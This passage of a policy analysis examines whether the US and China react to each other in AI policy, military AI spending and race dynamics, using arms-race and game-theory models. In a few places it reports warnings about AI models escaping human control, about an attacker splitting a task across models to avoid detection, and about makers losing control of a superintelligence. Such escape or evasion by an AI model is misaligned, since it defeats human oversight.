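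Richardson's equations have no place for an exchange of trade restrictions like this one.

### DeepSeek and the American action plan

On 20 January 2025, DeepSeek released R1, the model that Senator Schumer likened to Sputnik. Three days later Trump ordered his advisers to write an AI action plan within 180 days. The order, the White House's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025), sets the goal of "global AI dominance" but mentions neither China nor DeepSeek.

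R1 almost certainly didn't cause the order. American technology shares didn't fall sharply over R1 until 27 January, four days after Trump signed. He was also keeping a promise in the Republican platform of July 2024 to repeal President Biden's order on AI. The order's 180-day deadline fell on 22 July 2025, and the White House published the plan the next day. The United States would therefore have had an AI plan that month even without DeepSeek.

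DeepSeek could still have influenced what went into the plan, because the drafters had six months to think about it. They named China openly and wanted to counter Chinese influence in international bodies and check Chinese models for censorship. They also wanted more American open models, which anybody can download and adapt. DeepSeek's success is a likely reason for this last aim, since R1 was an open model that performed nearly as well as the best American ones. Chan thinks the White House was right to worry that a shortage of American open models helps Chinese models spread abroad. But American universities and start-ups already wanted open models for their own work before R1 appeared.

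The wording changed more than the funding. The plan recommends more than 90 actions by federal agencies, but only Congress can provide new funds for them. In another order that November, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025), Trump wrote that America was "in a race for global technology dominance" in AI. The 2016 reports were less blunt about competition between countries.

R1 was a company's product, so any American reaction to it was to a firm and not to the Chinese government. The American government may also have contributed to the model's development. Chan explains that Chinese laboratories worked so hard on efficiency because they were short of computing power, owing to American controls, weaker domestic chips and scarce capital. DeepSeek, for example, uses designs that activate only part of a model for each piece of text. If the controls encouraged R1, and R1 influenced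 the action plan, Washington was partly reacting to an effect of its own earlier policy. That would be close to a full round of action and reaction, although the middle step was a business decision.

### Three days in July 2025

On 26 July 2025, three days after the American plan came out, China published a Global AI Governance Action Plan. Premier Li Qiang opened the World AI Conference in Shanghai the same day and proposed a new international organisation for cooperation on AI. The White House wanted to export American technology to allies, while the Chinese government offered to share AI with developing countries and gave the United Nations a central role. Many commentators treated the two plans as rival bids for the rest of the world's support.

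Three days is too short to draft the Chinese plan as a response. The plan has 13 points, on subjects from energy use to data and technical standards, and several ministries must have had to agree on them. It also builds on a governance initiative that Xi Jinping announced in October 2023.

A government can choose a release date for a finished plan much faster than it can write one, and officials can change a speech overnight. Chinese officials could also have prepared for the American plan well in advance, because Trump's January order had made the July deadline public. The three-day gap is therefore compatible with a deliberate reply.

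The timing is also what one would expect if neither government had considered the other. The American date followed from a deadline, and the Shanghai conference takes place every year, usually in July. A premier opening an AI conference needs something to announce. The case for deliberate timing would be stronger if China had released the plan with no event attached.

China's plan doesn't name the United States, but Li warned at the conference that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies. He was probably thinking of American chip controls, but those had been in force for almost three years, so the remark isn't evidence that he was replying to the American plan of 23 July.

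### Which side reacts more

So far the United States has affected China's AI policy more than China has affected America's. American chip controls changed what Chinese laboratories could buy, how they designed their models and which industries the state supported. China's 2017 AI plan led, 19 months later, to an American executive order that had no budget.

China's influence on American policy is greater if one counts the controls themselves, which would make little sense without a Chinese rival. On that view, each government responds strongly to the other. The United States tries to slow China down, while China tries to make itself less vulnerable to those efforts. China can also try to slow the United States down, as it did with its ban on metal exports.

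The wording of official documents suggests a different asymmetry. American officials left China off a list of partners in 2016 and named it as a rival in 2025, whereas the State Council's 2017 plan referred only to developed countries in general. This difference may reveal more about domestic politics than about who is reacting to whom. A White House that wants money and laws from Congress has reason to name a rival, while the State Council doesn't have to win over an independent legislature.

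Chinese officials follow American policy. DigiChina's *Read What Top Chinese Officials Are Hearing About AI Competition and Policy*, a translated 2018 lecture to China's legislature, lists six countries with national AI strategies, starting with the United States. The others are Japan, Germany, Britain, France and Russia. The lecture shows that legislators heard about foreign plans, but it came a year after China adopted its own.

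### Different goals and direct rivalry

Chan is among the specialists who think the two countries want different things. He says Chinese policymakers want to use AI throughout the economy and are not aiming for AGI, although DeepSeek and Alibaba do talk about building it. Brookings attributes this to both constraints on the industry and Beijing's priorities. According to *Hedged Bets on the U.S.-China AI Race*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, American investors expect large gains from the most advanced models, while China spreads smaller investments across manufacturing and consumer products.

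China's emphasis on adoption doesn't mean that it is ahead in adoption. CSIS compares three surveys that contradict each other:

- In July 2024, SAS and Coleman Parkes found that 83 percent of Chinese organisations used generative AI, against 65 percent of American ones.
- In March 2025, McKinsey found almost no difference between Greater China (56 percent) and North America (57 percent).
- In November 2025, Microsoft put use among working-age people at 15.4 percent in China and 26.3 percent in the United States.

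The surveys asked about different things, and organisations can report using AI even when few of their employees use it. The difference between the two countries is much larger for industrial robots. China had about 2 million in its factories in 2024, five times as many as the United States. Chinese factories would probably have bought many of these robots anyway to offset rising wages, a problem that He mentions in her brief.

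Other writers see a direct rivalry. In a 2019 report for CNAS, Gregory Allen concluded that Xi and other Chinese leaders believe being at the forefront of AI is critical to military and economic competition between states. He also warned that any generalization about the Chinese leadership will oversimplify.

Chan and Allen disagree less than it seems, because Allen is describing what Chinese leaders think is at stake and Chan what they fund. A government can believe that AI will decide the balance of power and also conclude that robots and cheap models are the best way to use it. The 2017 plan contains both ideas, since it promises a "first-mover advantage" and sets its main numerical targets in terms of industrial output.

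Governments with different goals can still respond to each other. If Chinese laboratories concentrate on efficiency partly because they can't buy enough chips, American policy has made the two countries' approaches less alike. But efficiency saves money for everybody, so Chinese laboratories might pursue it even without a chip shortage. American laboratories and chipmakers are also moving to less precise number formats that need less computing power, though Chan thinks efficiency is more central to Chinese research.

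China's emphasis on physical products is less connected to what the United States does. China already made many of the world's electric cars, batteries and sensors, which share many parts with robots, so it would have had good reason to favour robotics even if American chips had remained freely available.

### How much of the investment governments control

Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft together planned to spend $650 billion in 2026, mostly on data centres and equipment, according to Chan. Alibaba, one of China's largest AI companies, plans to invest more than $53 billion over three years. That is about $18 billion a year, compared with an average of $163 billion for each of the four American firms. This compares companies rather than countries, since China has other large investors such as Tencent and Huawei.

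The American government can make it easier or harder for these four companies to build, through permits, power lines, tariffs and chip rules, and it has bought a stake in the chipmaker Intel. But it can't tell the four how much to spend. The $3 billion that the Trump administration counted as federal AI spending in 2017 is less than half a percent of what they planned to spend in 2026. Federal spending may well have grown since then, but it would have to be many times larger to rival theirs.

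The companies mainly compete with each other. If China had no AI industry, Microsoft would still worry about losing customers to Google. Most of the $650 billion is therefore not a response to China. Some of it might be an indirect response, if fear of China persuaded officials to approve data centres they would otherwise have delayed.

China added more than 540 gigawatts of generating capacity in 2025, about 80 percent of it solar and wind. It would have built most of these power plants anyway for its factories, homes and cars, so they are not a response to American data centres. The added capacity is still probably an advantage for Chinese AI, as Chan says.

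In China the boundary between public and private money is less clear. A new $138 billion national venture capital fund has robots among its main targets, but it also covers other technologies and is meant to run for 20 years, or about $7 billion a year. New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018) notes that Chinese technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before the government set targets. The State Council, like the American government, joined an effort already under way.

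### How AI policy spreads among Chinese provinces

Local governments provide 80 percent of China's public support for industry, according to CSIS. The 2018 lecture to China's legislature mentions AI policies from Beijing, Shanghai, Guangdong and Jiangsu, all issued within about a year of the national plan. Metz reports that one regional government promised $5 billion for AI and that the city of Beijing set aside $2 billion for a development park. Each sum was larger than the U.S. government's reported spending on unclassified AI research in 2015.

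Provincial governments were probably responding to the State Council and to each other. Local officials depend on their superiors for promotion, so they have reason to turn a national priority into a local plan. They also want to attract the same companies. CSIS finds that this contest for support lowers firms' profits, as in the electric car industry, where total profits fell by a third between 2017 and 2024.

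Ideas and programmes can also start locally. Shenzhen began offering awards of up to 1.5 million yuan to attract foreign-trained specialists in 2011, six years before China promised to recruit such people in its national AI plan. By the time of He's brief, the city also had an annual budget of 500 million yuan for robots, wearable devices and smart manufacturing.

This domestic spread can make China's reaction to the United States look larger than it is. Suppose an American announcement leads the State Council to issue a plan, and 20 provinces then add 1 billion yuan each. Chinese spending rises by 20 billion yuan, but only the State Council responded to the United States. If the State Council would have issued the plan anyway, none of the money is a response to the United States, even if the plan came soon after the American announcement.

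China's provinces suit an event-history model because all 31 provincial-level governments on the mainland share a political system but differ in income, industry and research capacity. The model could show whether provinces adopted AI plans sooner when many of their economic rivals had already done so. It would measure the State Council's influence poorly, because a national plan reaches every province in the same year.

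### Whether restraint is reciprocated

If each government builds up or restricts trade because of the other, each might also hold back when the other does. The best example is a truce over exports. In October 2025 China announced broad new controls on rare earths, metals needed for motors, magnets and chipmaking equipment. A few weeks later Trump and Xi met in South Korea. The United States then suspended, for a year, a rule that extended its export restrictions to companies' subsidiaries, and China did the same with its new controls. China also suspended its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States.

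These concessions were explicitly mutual, so readers don't need to infer influence from the dates. But the concessions were temporary and left the main chip controls of 2022 in place.

When the United States relaxed a restriction without such a bargain, China didn't respond in kind. In July 2025 the Trump administration decided to let Nvidia resume selling the H20 to China, a slower AI chip that it had blocked in April. Chinese regulators summoned Nvidia over alleged security risks and discouraged companies from buying the chip. The Chinese government had already decided that it couldn't rely on American suppliers, so it had little reason to let its companies depend on them again. Lifting a restriction may therefore not undo the reaction to it.

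The two countries' safety rules haven't moved together. When Trump revoked Biden's AI order in January 2025, China did not loosen its own rules in response, and its requirement to label AI-generated content took effect that September. China's binding rules for chatbots, in force since August 2023, had not led the United States to pass a similar federal law either.

Both governments took a more cautious approach in the autumn of 2026. On 29 September Trump and leading AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's term for all AI, according to Arnold & Porter's *What's In A Name?* (2026). Under the accord, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year, as Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline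 for external auditor* (2026).

On 3 November, five weeks after the accord, China's economic planning agency said the country would speed up AI legislation and set safety standards covering the whole life of an AI system. The Chinese news site ifeng reported this in *China fits AI with a 'safety valve'* (2026). *What practical challenges does global AI governance face?* (2026), an essay published the same month in the Communist Party's theory journal, Qiushi, warned that advanced models already show signs of escaping human control. It also warned that an intelligence explosion, in which AI rapidly improves itself, could threaten human survival. Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment called this the strongest language on such risks in such an authoritative Chinese outlet, according to *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

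Five weeks is long enough for the accord to have affected what Chinese officials announced, but they had been considering an AI law since at least 2023, when the State Council put one on its legislative agenda. Trump had domestic reasons too, because AI had become an issue in the congressional elections of November 2026. Both governments may also have been reacting to the very rapid improvement in AI systems during the year, which officials in both countries could see.

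The two steps are also hard to compare, because American companies made voluntary promises with dates, while China promised binding rules but has not published them. If China passes a law in 2027, mentions of the American accord by officials during the drafting would suggest that China was responding to the United States. If Washington then made any of the companies' promises compulsory, that would suggest it was responding to China.

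Trump has made American restraint depend partly on China. In early November 2026 he told reporters "I don't mind guardrails", provided they didn't leave the United States far behind China, as Reuters reported in *Trump says AI risks can be managed* (2026). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that his government opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations* (2026). His condition about China could support mutual restraint if China adopted strict rules and American officials believed it enforced them. It could also justify having no American rules for as long as those officials doubted that China had done so.

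Talks could reduce such doubts. American and Chinese officials held their first formal meeting on AI risks in Geneva in May 2024, and that November Biden and Xi agreed that humans, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In April 2026 Chan was still urging the two governments to consider common safety protocols and a channel for reporting suspicious use of AI models. He argued for sharing such reports because an attacker could divide a task between American and Chinese models so that no single company saw enough of it to raise the alarm.

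## Whether military AI programmes react to rivals

If action-reaction models fit AI anywhere, they should fit military AI, because armed forces exist to fight other armed forces. Governments decide what to buy, usually with particular opponents in mind.

Military AI is still a poor fit, because satellites can photograph shipyards but not software updates. The same image-recognition program might also run on a drone, in a headquarters and in a repair depot, under three different budget lines.

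Much of the software is also commercial. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that American security agencies depend on AI infrastructure they don't own. China's military has asked suppliers for a DeepSeek-based system to control groups of unmanned vehicles, according to Emerging Technology Observatory's *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*. When companies release better models, both countries' armed forces can improve at the same time without either reacting to the other.

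*The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) reviews 43 works that draw lessons for AI from nuclear history. Scholars tend to reject the term "arms race" for AI as a whole but agree that the competition could include an arms race in military applications.

### Scharre's spending test

In a 2021 article for the Texas National Security Review, Paul Scharre of the think tank CNAS used Michael Wallace's 1979 definition of an arms race. Under that definition, the military spending of two or more countries must grow abnormally fast at the same time, because of their rivalry and not domestic pressures. Wallace considered growth of 4 to 5 percent a year after inflation normal. In an arms race, growth exceeds 10 percent and can reach 25 percent.

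Scharre cited an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in fiscal year 2020, about 0.7 percent of its budget, and concluded that this was far too little to count as an arms race. He later told Rodriguez, a podcast host, that the share was roughly 1 percent, and described the rivalry with China as an "adoption competition".

Wallace's definition concerns total military spending, so the size of AI's share of the budget matters as well as how fast it grows. If the Pentagon had doubled its spending on AI research in 2020, its total spending would have risen by only 0.7 percent.

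The American figures are now much larger. DefenseScoop's *DOD moves to make its largest-ever investment in drones and anti-drone weapons* (2026) reports that in April 2026 the Pentagon requested $53.6 billion for autonomy, drones and supplying forces under attack. A year earlier it had requested $13.4 billion for autonomous systems. Almost all the new money was for the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group (DAWG), whose budget would rise from $225.9 million to $54.6 billion.

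Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon Seeks $75 Billion for Drones in Record Budget Ask* (2026) reports that the whole defence request was $1.5 trillion, 42 percent more than the current year's budget. The current budget is therefore about $1.06 trillion, and the increase for DAWG alone would raise total military spending by about 5 percent, as much as Wallace's figure for normal annual growth.

These figures aren't directly comparable with Scharre's, because a drone budget also pays for airframes, motors and batteries. They were also only a request. Most of DAWG's money depended on reconciliation, a procedure for passing budget bills by a simple majority in the Senate (Breaking Defense, 2026). By the summer, leading Republican appropriators doubted there would be such a bill (Lackey, 2026, *The Pentagon’s AI Strategy Has a Funding Problem*). Senate appropriators moved nearly $69 billion of the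 administration's one-time requests, for all kinds of weapons, into their regular bill.

The Pentagon's chief technology officer, Emil Michael, said that without reconciliation the department might give up some traditional weapons to buy cheap autonomous ones (quoted in Freedberg, 2026, *Pentagon may ‘sacrifice’ traditional weapons to buy more drones if reconciliation fails*). Spending on military AI would then grow quickly while total spending hardly changed, and Wallace's test would not detect that growth.

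China's official defence budget rose by 7 percent in 2026, to 1.91 trillion yuan (about $277 billion), AFP reported in *China raises defence budget by 7% for 2026* (2026). This was the eleventh consecutive year of single-digit growth, according to Nishanth P and Sankar's *China announces defence budget increase of 7%* (2026).

Outside estimates of Chinese military spending are higher than the official figure. CSIS's *What Does China Really Spend on its Military?* cites an estimate of $335.5 billion for 2025, compared with about $246.5 billion officially. A higher estimate doesn't mean that spending is growing faster than China admits. For the total to grow by 10 percent while the official part grows by 7 percent, the other $89 billion would have to grow by about 18 percent.

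Much less is known about how much of this money goes to AI. CSET estimated from contracts awarded in 2020 that the PLA spent at least $1.6 billion a year on AI-related equipment. The Record gives CSET's upper estimate as $2.7 billion and says this put China on par with the American military. That is hard to reconcile with Scharre's $5 billion, probably because the estimates cover different things. For 2023 and 2024, CSET's *Pulling Back the Curtain on China’s Military-Civil Fusion* identifies 2,857 AI-related contract awards, but a count of contracts doesn't show how fast spending is growing.

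Scharre's conclusion that there is no arms race still holds, but his main reason for it is weaker, because American plans are no longer obviously too small for one. Wallace's definition requires abnormal growth on both sides, and according to the published figures, only the United States is planning it.

### What American strategies give as the reason

The Pentagon and the White House have published four main documents on military AI since 2018.

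| Document | Rivals named | Approach to safety |
|---|---|---|
| Defence AI strategy, 2018 | China and Russia | Lead in ethics and encourage responsible use abroad |
| Data and AI strategy, 2023 | China | Adopt AI "safely and swiftly" |
| Defence AI strategy, January 2026 | None | Accept more risk in return for speed |
| Presidential memorandum, June 2026 | None | Adopt AI faster, with testing and accountability |

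In 2018 the Department of Defense warned that Chinese and Russian investment in military AI threatened to erode American advantages. It also wanted AI to predict when parts would fail and to reduce paperwork, which would be useful even without rivals. In 2023 the department wrote that China and other competitors had "widely communicated their intentions" to field military AI. This is evidence that it was reacting to rivals' announced plans rather than to systems they had built. Kathleen Hicks, then deputy defence secretary, said the United States did not seek an AI arms race with China, according to the South China Morning Post.

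Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth took the opposite view in January 2026, writing of an "AI arms race" in the strategy of the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He also told officials that moving too slowly was a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that doesn't reliably do what people intend.

Yet Hegseth tied the pace to American companies rather than to China. He wanted the newest commercial models in service within 30 days of public release, a deadline that does not depend on how much AI the PLA buys.

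Only some of the strategy's seven flagship projects have much to do with rivals. Ender's Foundry is meant to improve simulations so that American forces stay ahead of "AI-enabled adversaries", while Enterprise Agents is for office work.

In June, Trump issued *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which also refers only to unnamed "competitors". The trade truce of late 2025 may explain why neither 2026 document names China. Both have classified annexes, which may name it.

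### Intelligentized warfare

Chinese leaders describe the PLA's modernisation as a move from mechanization (better machinery) to informatization (networks and data) and then to "intelligentization", the use of AI and other new technologies. The aim is to find weak points in an opponent's military systems, such as sensors and command posts, and to strike them faster than people could without AI.

Chinese officers were already writing about AI when Kania studied their thinking in *Battlefield Singularity* (2017). The American strategy of 2018 therefore can't have prompted that writing, although earlier American programmes may have contributed. Scharre notes that some Chinese scholars imagine a battlefield "singularity", at which combat becomes too fast for human decisions, and that American scholars call much the same thing "hyperwar". They may have borrowed the idea from each other or reached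 it separately by considering the speed of computers.

Probasco, Bresnick and McFaul (2026), in *China’s Military AI Wish List*, examined more than 9,000 AI-related requests that the PLA published in 2023 and 2024. Many were for technology to detect American ships and submarines or to counter American satellites. One was for technology to control more than 80 aircraft at once over distances of more than 200 miles.

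These requests suggest that the PLA is reacting to the United States, but mainly to its navy and satellites rather than its AI. A regression of Chinese AI spending on American AI spending might therefore show no relationship, even if the PLA bought all its AI in response to American forces.

The PLA also has domestic reasons for wanting AI. It regards its officer corps as weak and hopes software can help officers make decisions. It would have this problem even if the United States had no military AI. Some of the requests are for face and gait recognition, which can help guard bases in China.

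It is harder to tell whether the war in Ukraine influenced these purchases, because a procurement request specifies what a system must do, not where the idea came from. The interest in countering satellites could come from the war, in which Starlink satellites kept units connected, or from a much older worry about American satellites.

Industry's influence is also unclear. China's large defence companies have struggled to develop this technology, so the PLA is approaching commercial suppliers. However, CSET finds that state-owned companies and research institutions with long-standing military ties still lead. Most requests in the wish list have small budgets and deadlines of three to six months. This looks more like experimentation than a crash programme, though the PLA presumably keeps its most important projects secret.

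### Replicator and GenAI.mil

The best-documented reaction to a rival is Replicator, which US Deputy Defense Secretary Kathleen Hicks announced in August 2023. DefenseScoop reported that the Pentagon planned to counter China by fielding thousands of autonomous systems within two years. Hicks presented them as an answer to China's larger numbers of ships, missiles and people. The design fits her explanation, since thousands of cheap, expendable machines make more sense against a large fleet than against insurgents. Here too, though, the United States was using AI to offset a Chinese advantage in something other than AI.

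Replicator had difficulty meeting its targets. The Pentagon moved it to Special Operations Command in late 2025, where it became DAWG, according to DroneXL (2026).

Officials gave a different reason when they requested the enormous increase in DAWG's budget in April 2026. Lieutenant General Steven Whitney told DefenseScoop that American forces needed to use what Ukraine had shown about fighting drones with drones, cheaply and in large numbers. This is learning, because officials had seen results in a real war, while the drafters of civilian AI strategies almost never had such evidence. The Pentagon may still have China in mind as its opponent, but the war in Ukraine better explains why the request grew so suddenly.

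Wars had shaped American military AI before. By 2018 the armed forces were using algorithms to identify targets faster in Iraq and Syria (Congressional Research Service, *Artificial Intelligence and National Security*, 2018). Their opponents there were mostly insurgents, not a rival with advanced AI.

GenAI.mil gives the Pentagon's three million soldiers and civilian staff access to commercial AI models. Nobody has documented that it was a reaction to a rival. Hegseth included it in a strategy full of language about a race, but named no Chinese programme that it was meant to match. Many large employers were giving their staff chatbots at the time, and the Pentagon had the same reasons to do so.

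American companies also have a financial interest in such programmes. In 2025 the data company Palantir won an Army contract worth up to $10 billion, according to The Star's *The AI race* (2026). Lackey, whose firm sells planning software to the armed forces, wants Congress to set aside money for AI software. He discloses this interest, and the gap he describes is real. The war with Iran had drained the accounts that pay for most such software, but the White House's emergency request of $87.6 billion included no dedicated money for it. The request came less than three weeks after Trump had ordered the security agencies to speed up their use of AI. If fear of a rival were driving every part of the programme, one would expect funding to follow the order more closely.

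### Reacting to an imagined rival

Because military AI programmes are secret, governments have to react to estimates of what their rivals are doing. Scharre quotes Robert Work, a former deputy defence secretary, asking how the United States would respond "if our competitors go to Terminators" that decide faster than people, even if they decide badly. As far as anybody knew, no competitor had done so. But a planner who takes the question seriously may recommend more automation, and the other side's planners, who can't see inside the new systems either, may then do the same. Scharre also gives an older example from the First World War, when Germany's interest in chemical weapons came partly from fears about French work on poison gas.

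In Richardson's equations, a small mistake about a rival's arsenal can have a large effect. In the earlier example with reactions of 0.4, costs of 0.5 and grievances of 10, both countries settle at 100 units. Suppose each believes that the other has 5 more units than it does. Each then adds an extra 0.4 × 5 = 2 units a year, which has the same effect as raising its grievance from 10 to 12, and both settle at 120 instead of 100. A researcher who saw only the two arsenals couldn't tell this mistake from an old grudge or successful lobbying, because all three would appear in the same constant.

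Governments can also underestimate a rival and build too little. But overestimates may be more common, because officials usually suffer more for missing a threat than for exaggerating one, and agencies can use a frightening estimate to ask for money. *AI and the Logic of Arms Racing* (2026), a University of Chicago thesis, raises the same concern as Arbel and Tokson, that talk of a race helps create one.

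Trump's memorandum accuses competitors of using military AI "with little regard for appropriate human oversight", which would be hard to check. The Chinese requests for software to help officers make decisions don't show whether this is true of China. Such software can keep a person in charge, but the requests exclude classified projects, which may not. The memorandum also orders the intelligence agencies to prioritise collecting information on foreign AI, which could correct some mistaken estimates.

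The lack of data makes it just as hard to show that there is no race. The American drone budget mixes AI with hardware, and some programmes are classified. The Chinese requests cover only two years, which is too short to establish a trend, and they are no longer online for other researchers to examine. Probasco and colleagues chose not to count them by type because many were too vague or covered several tasks. Spending on military AI could be growing quickly on both sides, and nobody outside the two governments would be able to show it.

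### Norms on military AI

Voluntary norms have spread mainly among allies. In February 2023 the United States launched a political declaration on the responsible military use of AI, whose principles include testing systems and keeping them under a responsible chain of command. More than 50 countries have endorsed it, most of them American allies and partners, but China and Russia have not.

The United States and China initially found some agreement at international summits on military AI. Both endorsed a general call to action in The Hague in 2023, but China declined to endorse a more detailed document in Seoul the following year. At the third summit, in Spain in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the declaration, and the United States and China did not. The two rivals' clearest shared commitment is still the one Biden and Xi made in 2024 to keep decisions on nuclear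 weapons under human control.

The United States has also moved away from norms it once promoted. In 2018 the Pentagon hoped publishing its ethical guidelines would encourage other nations to use AI responsibly. In January 2026 Hegseth dismissed the earlier approach to "Responsible AI" as "utopian idealism" and required AI contracts to allow "any lawful use". China's behaviour doesn't explain this change very well, since Hegseth's stated objections were to the ideology of American AI models and the limits American companies put on their use.

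Trump's memorandum restored some of the older language. It calls for reliable and controllable systems, holds commanders accountable for how they use AI, and orders a new version of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons, with an annual review. Chinese officials will be able to read any parts of the new directive that the Pentagon publishes, but not the memorandum's classified annex.

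## What mutual response implies for racing and restraint

If the Pentagon slowed its drone programme, China might slow its own, or it might carry on and gain an advantage. Which it does depends on why it is building drones. A country that wants AI to guard its bases or make up for weak officers will buy it whatever the United States does, but one that builds drones because it fears American ones may build fewer as the threat shrinks.

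In Richardson's equations, the more strongly a rival reacts, the more one country's restraint lowers the rival's level. With a cost coefficient of 0.5, a permanent cut of ten units by one country eventually lowers its rival's level by eight units if the rival's reaction coefficient is 0.4, by two if it is 0.1, and not at all if it is zero.

### A game between two states

Suppose two states must each choose to race towards a powerful AI system or hold back. The table gives one state's payoffs, and the other's are the same with the roles reversed.

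| | Rival restrains | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| State restrains | 4 | 0 |
| State races | 3 | 2 |

If p is the chance that the rival restrains, restraint earns 4p on average. Racing earns 3p + 2(1 − p), or p + 2, so restraint is better if p is greater than two thirds. Game theorists call this a trust dilemma. Both states would rather restrain together than race together, but each will race if it doubts the other enough.

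If the lone racer's payoff rises from 3 to 5, racing has an expected payoff of 3p + 2, where p is the probability that the rival restrains. That is more than the 4p from restraint for any p. The game is then a prisoner's dilemma, in which both states race and get 2 each, although they would get 4 each if both restrained.

So far the rival's choice hasn't depended on the state's own. Suppose instead that the rival decides after seeing what the state does. If the rival has a 60 percent chance of restraining whatever it sees, restraint earns the state 2.4 in the trust dilemma and racing earns 2.6. If that chance stays at 60 percent after restraint but falls to 10 percent after racing, racing earns 2.1. Even in the prisoner's dilemma, racing would then earn 2.3, less than restraint. A rival that reacts strongly can make restraint the better choice in a game where racing would otherwise always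 earn more.

### Beliefs that change the game

The lone racer's payoff depends mostly on what a government thinks it would gain by winning. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who expects complete military dominance for whoever owns superintelligence, AI far more capable than people at almost everything. A government that agrees with him would put the payoff at 5 or higher.

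Fearon, whose arms-race model has states stop building once they are safe, doubts that AI would bring such dominance. In a chapter of Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that even AGI couldn't reliably destroy a nuclear rival's weapons in a first strike. Nobody could test such an attack beforehand, and the defender could use decoys or other ways of delivering its warheads. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung also raise the possibility, in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), that spies might quickly erase a lead. A government that finds these points convincing would put the payoff nearer 3.

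The danger of losing control of the technology also changes the incentive to race. Suppose that in the prisoner's dilemma any race, even with one racer, has a 20 percent chance of ending in a disaster worth −5 to each state. The lone racer's average payoff then falls from 5 to 3, the payoff from a mutual race falls from 2 to 0.6, and the lone restrainer's falls from 0 to −1. The game becomes a trust dilemma, in which a state does better by restraining itself if its rival's chance of restraining is above 62 percent.

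Fear of defeat makes restraint harder. In the original trust dilemma, a state that values restraining alone at −2 instead of 0 needs to be 80 percent sure that its rival will also show restraint. Rendall and colleagues quote a warning by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang that officials might think like those in the Cold War who said "Better dead than Red", and accept a double-digit risk of losing control rather than fall behind.

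### The number of competitors and what they know

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race to build AI among n teams, each with a capability between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a safety level s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team whose capability minus s is highest always wins. Its AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

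A team gets a payoff of 1 if its own AI works, 1 − e if another team's AI works, and 0 if there is a disaster, where e stands for enmity. At e = 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster.

If nobody knows how capable any team is, including their own, every team chooses

$$s = \frac{\mu}{en}$$

or complete safety if this comes to more than 1. More teams and more enmity both make the race more dangerous. A larger μ makes it safer, because differences in skill then matter more than cutting corners. The formulas that Armstrong and colleagues derive give these chances of disaster when μ is 2:

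| What the teams know | Two teams, e = 1 | Five teams, e = 1 | Two teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 33% | 67% | 19% |
| Everybody's capability | 42% | 67% | 23% |

Knowing about capabilities can raise the risk because teams use that knowledge to decide when to gamble. A team that knows it is weak skimps on safety to have any chance of winning, and a leader that sees a rival close behind does the same to stay ahead. But openness sometimes lowers the risk. With two teams, e = 0.5 and μ = 0.5, making all capabilities public lowers it from 78 to 67 percent.

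Armstrong and colleagues assume a strong mutual response. They describe each team lowering its safety a little because the others have, until no team would gain by lowering it further. The model shows where this process would end, but not whether real competitors behave this way.

### When openness makes a race safer

In the model of Armstrong and colleagues, the smallest lead guarantees victory. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck, and their competitors are two states. If a state's performance k is its capability minus its safety level, its chance of winning is

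$$P(i \text{ wins}) = \frac{e^{mk_i}}{e^{mk_i} + e^{mk_j}}$$

where e is now the mathematical constant and m measures how decisive a lead is. A lead of 0.1 gives a state a 52 percent chance of winning if m is 1, 65 percent if m is 6 and 95 percent if m is 30.

Races are generally safer when decisiveness (m) is low, because a state has little reason to sacrifice safety for a lead that hardly improves its odds. The effect of openness also depends on decisiveness. If the two states learn each other's capabilities, they may find that they are far apart and relax, or that they are close and cut corners on safety. In the example that Emery-Xu and colleagues plot, public knowledge is safer than secrecy when m is below about 6 and more dangerous when it is above.

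Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the danger of secrecy with the missile gap of the late 1950s. The US Air Force believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead in long-range missiles, and Khrushchev encouraged this belief by boasting that Soviet factories made them "like sausages". In 1961 the United States, which had 40 such missiles, learned that the Soviet Union had only four. Yet by 1965 the United States had more than 1,000. The false estimate explains only the start of this build-up, unless Washington had ordered most of the missiles before discovering the mistake.

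Their example of public knowledge fits better. President Eisenhower had given the American satellite programme low priority until the Soviet Union launched Sputnik in October 1957, for everyone to see. The United States then sped up its own programme and put a satellite in orbit four months later.

The collection by Kreps and colleagues includes conflicting views on speed and openness. Sarah Kreps thinks the most dangerous time is the period before AGI, when governments can't tell how far their rivals have got, and that a faster and more transparent race might be more stable. Miles Brundage thinks fast competition is dangerous in itself, because it rewards cutting corners. Openness should reduce the risk of a war that starts from a misjudgement, which is Kreps's worry. But if it revealed that the race was close, it could also make accidents more likely, and these are among Brundage's concerns.

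### Whether fear of superintelligence favours trust

Katzke and Futerman ask what else follows from the two assumptions behind the case for racing: that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states understand this and act rationally to survive. They don't try to predict whether superintelligence is coming.

Three dangers follow. A rival that expected to lose might attack the leader's data centres before the project was finished. An AI that could defeat a superpower's armed forces would threaten its makers too if they lost control of it. And the few people in charge of it would have the same advantage over their fellow citizens as over foreign states, which could end democracy in the country that won.

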